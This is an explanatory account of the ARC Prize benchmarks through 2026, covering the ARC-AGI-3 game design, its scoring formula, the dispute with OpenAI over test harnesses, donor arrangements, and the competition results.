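The second ARC Prize ran on Kaggle from March to November 2025 and offered $700,000 for a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Entrants had about $50 of computing power per submission, or $0.42 per puzzle according to eWeek (2025). They now had to publish their code before learning their final scores.

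Chollet and colleagues count 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. The winning team, NVARC, reached 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, and the grand prize again went unclaimed. NVARC built on the previous year's winning method, test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on each puzzle's examples before answering. The team also generated many practice puzzles. The top paper prize went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for a network with only 7 million parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. Her network solved 8% of ARC-AGI-2 by repeatedly correcting its own answer.

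Commercial models had moved ahead by then. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. The start-up Poetiq did better with a harness, software that feeds a model information and passes on its answers. Poetiq's harness made Google's Gemini 3 Pro propose solutions, check them and try again. This raised Gemini's score from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31, more than the $17 the foundation had spent per puzzle on human testers.

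Those scores may overstate what the models can learn from scratch. ARC-AGI stores its colours as numbers, and the foundation's prompts don't explain which number stands for which colour. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of the model that reasons for longer, correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its working. It must have learned the code from ARC material in its training data. This doesn't mean it had seen the hidden puzzles, and the foundation could not tell how much the familiarity helped or whether any company had intended it. But hidden puzzles that closely resemble public ones are a weaker test of learning than Kamradt assumed in his 2024 essay. The foundation was already preparing ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the grid puzzles with games.

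### Donors and US policy

As president, Kamradt runs an organisation that takes money from some of the companies whose models it tests. It began announcing public donations in February 2025. ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress* lists gifts totalling about $713,500, plus an undisclosed sum from the investment firm a16z. Google tops the list with $100,000. In November, ARC Prize announced that five AI labs were sponsoring ARC-AGI-3.

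The foundation says that donations have no influence on testing or scores. It also appointed four outside academics to audit its procedures, including Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute. These measures protect the scoring better than the design of the tests. According to the donations page, some donors may join advisory groups that contribute to the criteria for future benchmarks, and the foundation may invite large contributors onto its board. A lab could therefore benefit by helping to decide what the next test measures, without tampering with a score. Nothing suggests that any lab has done this.

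In March 2025 the foundation asked the White House to take the lead in setting international AI standards, create a central government office for AI benchmarks and support independent testing organisations (ARC Prize, *Benchmarks Matter*). After the government published its AI Action Plan that July, ARC Prize (2025) said that all three recommendations had "made it into the final plan". But by ARC Prize's own account, the plan divided evaluation work among four bodies rather than giving it to the single office the foundation had requested. The overlap also doesn't show that the foundation's letter influenced the plan. Lauren Wagner, who handles policy for the foundation, signed the letter, so it is better evidence of the organisation's position than of Kamradt's own views.

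## Building and defending the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 2026

The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games, in March 2026. Players get no instructions and have to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. In an interview that spring for Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Kamradt said there was "no other way to do it", because a static puzzle can't test whether a player can plan far ahead or keep updating its understanding of an unfamiliar world.

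### How the games work

According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game uses a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player controls it with some selection of five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. In the game cd82, for example, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint, and the player must use both to copy a target in the top left corner.

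The first level of every game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures. The foundation keeps their working titles secret, in case a title gives away the goal.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. Another 55 form the semi-private set, and the last 55 are fully private and determine the competition results. The public games are deliberately easier and leave out many of the mechanics in the hidden ones, so training on them should help less than it did with the grid puzzles.

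### The scoring rule

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. Ten members of the public try each game. The human baseline *h* for a level is the median number of actions among those who finished it (the higher of the two middle figures if the number of finishers is even). If the model takes *a* actions, its score for the level is:

*S* = (min(1.15, *h*/*a*))²

Suppose the baseline is 10 actions. A model that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. Squaring the ratio penalizes trial and error more heavily, since a plain ratio would give 50% to the model that took 20 actions. Only moves in the game count, so thinking does not lower the score. Official runs stop a model after five times the human median, so the paper's example, in which 100 actions against a baseline of 10 earn 1%, could not occur on the leaderboard.

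Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first carries 1/15 of the weight and the fifth 5/15. A model that matched the human baseline on the first three levels and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all games. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at launch, scored 0.5%. A model would get about the same score by matching the baseline on the first level, a tutorial, in one game out of 13 and failing everywhere else.

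A score of 100% is well above typical human performance. As with ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's claim that people can solve every game means only that at least two testers finished each one.

### Making 135 games

Kamradt had never worked in game development. The team began with a lead designer and one engineer using Unity, a commercial game engine, but making simple pixel games with it was far too slow. They replaced it with their own Python engine, built to run at 1,000 frames a second or more. Speed mattered because automated checks played up to a million random moves, which take about 17 minutes at that rate.

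The foundation hired eleven developers in-house, Kamradt told Push to Talk. The paper thanks 17 by name, a difference that turnover may explain, since he also mentioned having to fire some. He said the operations involved more work than he had expected, including interviews, quality checks and a switch to variable pay halfway through. Each game went through four stages:

1. **Specification.** A developer described the idea in half a page, and the rest of the team criticised it.
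2. **Internal.** The developer built a prototype for colleagues to play.
3. **External.** People who had never seen the game tried to finish it. If too few succeeded, the developer watched replays to see where they got stuck, and reworked it.
4. **Done.** The finished game was ready to go into one of the three sets.

Developers often found it harder to come up with ideas than to program them, and they got the most done when they worked on three or four games at once. To judge whether two games were different enough, the team checked whether one program could solve both and still be less than half as long as two separate solutions. Each level also had to be hard enough that a program pressing buttons at random would win no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although the paper allows for lucky wins in tutorials.

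The outside testers came to a centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions, which ran three days a week. They earned about as much as the ARC-AGI-2 testers. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The benchmark needed only about a third of those games. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

The foundation also tested the format with AI developers before the launch, releasing three games in July 2025. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), which Kamradt wrote, calls them the foundation's "first contact with reality" in the new format. The research company Tufa Labs won the accompanying contest with 12.58% on three hidden games. Its network learned to predict which actions would change the screen. This made its search for a winning sequence less random but didn't amount to understanding the rules.

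### Kamradt's case that there was no AGI yet

Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Kamradt argued that AGI had not arrived, because people could do its tasks and AI could not. He liked the argument because it was falsifiable.

Kamradt's conclusion depends on the foundation's definition of AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. Under that definition, a single skill that people pick up in minutes and an AI can't learn is enough to show that the AI isn't AGI. But a model could master ARC-AGI-3 without being AGI, as Lukas Donkers, the first game developer the foundation hired, told Push to Talk. Someone with a looser definition, such as AI that can do most office work, could accept all the scores and still reject Kamradt's conclusion.

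The premise that AI "cannot" do the tasks is easier to attack, because a low score shows only that a model failed under the foundation's test conditions. Choosing those conditions was Kamradt's most disputed decision. In official runs, the foundation gave models a short prompt and no tools. It added no harness designed to help with the games, because Kamradt believed that smarter models would need less and less of one and that AGI would need none.

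Kamradt accepted whatever a company put behind its public API as part of the model, because it had to serve many kinds of customer. The API is the interface through which developers' programs send requests to the model. He did not count a clever prompt or custom program in front of the API, because it might contain a person's ideas about how to play. A special version of the model trained for ARC-AGI-3 would not count either.

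The foundation had evidence for this policy. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The paper concludes that such gains don't carry over to unfamiliar games. But the result also shows that a model that had scored zero could play at least one game very well once it could search its own history with code.

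Kamradt blamed the low scores on the models. He said companies had trained them heavily for coding, and that they would mistake an unfamiliar game for Pac-Man or Battleships and keep playing it that way. In May, the foundation examined 160 replays from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports the same habit in GPT-5.5, which treated one game as Breakout. Models also identified what a key did without working out the rule behind it, and they could win a level without learning the game. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game in 37 actions even though it misread a click as teleporting its character. It carried the mistake into the second level, where it got stuck.

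Kamradt put the reaction to ARC-AGI-3 at about 60% favourable and said that serious people were rarely among the critics. That changed in July.

### OpenAI's objection

On 29 July, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI published OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, although it had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. The foundation's May analysis prompted them to read the model's own attempts, and they traced much of its confusion to two features of the official harness:

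- **Lost reasoning.** After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.
- **Lost history.** Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages. A single board has 4,096 cells, so the model could see about 40 boards at most.

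Bigio and Sanders ran the public games again through OpenAI's newer API. This time the model kept its reasoning, and when the record grew too long, the API condensed it, a method called compaction, instead of cutting off the beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as many output tokens. They estimated that the average human tester had scored 48% on the same games.

This comparison was sound because both runs used the same model and the same games. It also casts doubt on part of the May diagnosis, since a model that loses its reasoning after every move will have trouble carrying a lesson from one level to the next. But 38.3% is not comparable with official scores, which come from the harder semi-private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared it with the 30.2% that Anthropic's model had reached on those harder games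 five days earlier, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

The foundation replied that a common setup without company-specific settings kept comparisons fair. This is a good reason for having a standard test, but Kamradt's own rule supported OpenAI's case. Both settings were available through a public API, OpenAI used them in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and nobody had designed them for ARC-AGI-3. The foundation may also have tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered, in which case the common setup was not neutral.

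Chollet largely conceded the point. He told critics that harnesses built for the benchmark were still not allowed, but that general settings open to all API users were acceptable. Using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", which he could accept if the foundation clearly reported the settings and the cost. A low score had partly reflected the test setup, as it had for Claude 2.1 on Kamradt's needle test before a prompt change raised the model's score.

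### Two harnesses and GPT-6 Astra

The foundation now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it keeps. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own memory features, which preserve hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, the two answer "different evaluation questions". The Standard harness is better for comparing models on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter harness is closer to what a developer can get from the product.

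On 3 September, Kamradt reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of the state of play. In May, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had recognized what a key did but failed to turn it into a rule.

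In the Standard runs, Astra scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort, which cost less because it finished games in fewer moves. Effort hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to none. Memory was evidently a much bigger obstacle than a lack of thinking time.

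OpenAI presented the launch as the start of the AGI era, and many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later explained that the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain in under two months. Brian Buntz of *R&D World* (2026) had put Astra's lower score first in his report of 3 September.

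The foundation said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop said the evidence for that was lacking. This is consistent with Donkers's warning in the spring. But Kamradt had made the falsifiable claim that people could do these tasks and AI could not, and for ARC-AGI-3 that was no longer true. The claim fails even with the Standard harness, where the score of 62.7% on the harder games is already above OpenAI's estimate for the average person on the easier ones. Donkers had also predicted, speaking for himself, that only a completely new kind of system would solve the benchmark and that a big lab could not do it with money and computing power, but Astra came from a big lab about five months after the launch.

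### The results of December 2026

The foundation announced its 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest scores for leading models with each harness. The score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness. The table lists it under Provider Adapter because it is too high to be the Standard score.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
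|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The three newest models score nearly the same with the Provider Adapter, so those results no longer help much in judging which is best. Their scores are more than 30 points apart with the Standard harness, and Anthropic's model leads. The foundation's policy is to label the harness for every result, but its summary table lists 100% for GPT-6.2 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in the same column without harness labels. Readers may therefore make the same comparison that misled reporters in September.

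Four teams in the competition passed the old target of 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the best score a year earlier had been 24%. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25% and won what EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls the first ARC-AGI grand prize. Because this was the last year for ARC-AGI-2, the foundation had promised to pay that prize to the best team whatever its score, but Chen would also have earned it under the old rule.

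Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize for that track went unclaimed. Entrants could build any harness but had to run open models offline on limited hardware. Tufa had also come first in an interim round that closed at the end of June, with a small model that wrote and ran Python code to play the games. According to ARC Prize, the team found that the model did worse with hand-made tools than when left to improvise.

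Another highly ranked entry relied on written notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test a guess about the rules with a few moves, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files. The files remain available when the context window fills up. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, which is separate from the final ranking.

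These scores count against the foundation's claim in the spring that purpose-built harnesses don't help with unseen games. The competition games were hidden, and the methods that worked were fairly general ways of remembering and testing ideas. But entrants had months to adjust their systems, and 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions, an average of nearly 12 each. The first prize for research papers went to Alexis Fox and colleagues, for a method that lets a model use code to search a complete record of the game. Fox had also worked on the Duke harness, which the foundation had used as an example of why harness scores don't belong on its official leaderboard.

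The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test for an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. The organisers accept that AI can work through open problems once somebody has stated them formally, and cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The new test will therefore need to distinguish invention from skilled problem-solving. It will also need a human baseline, and ordinary testers may find inventing something much harder than finishing a game in seven minutes.
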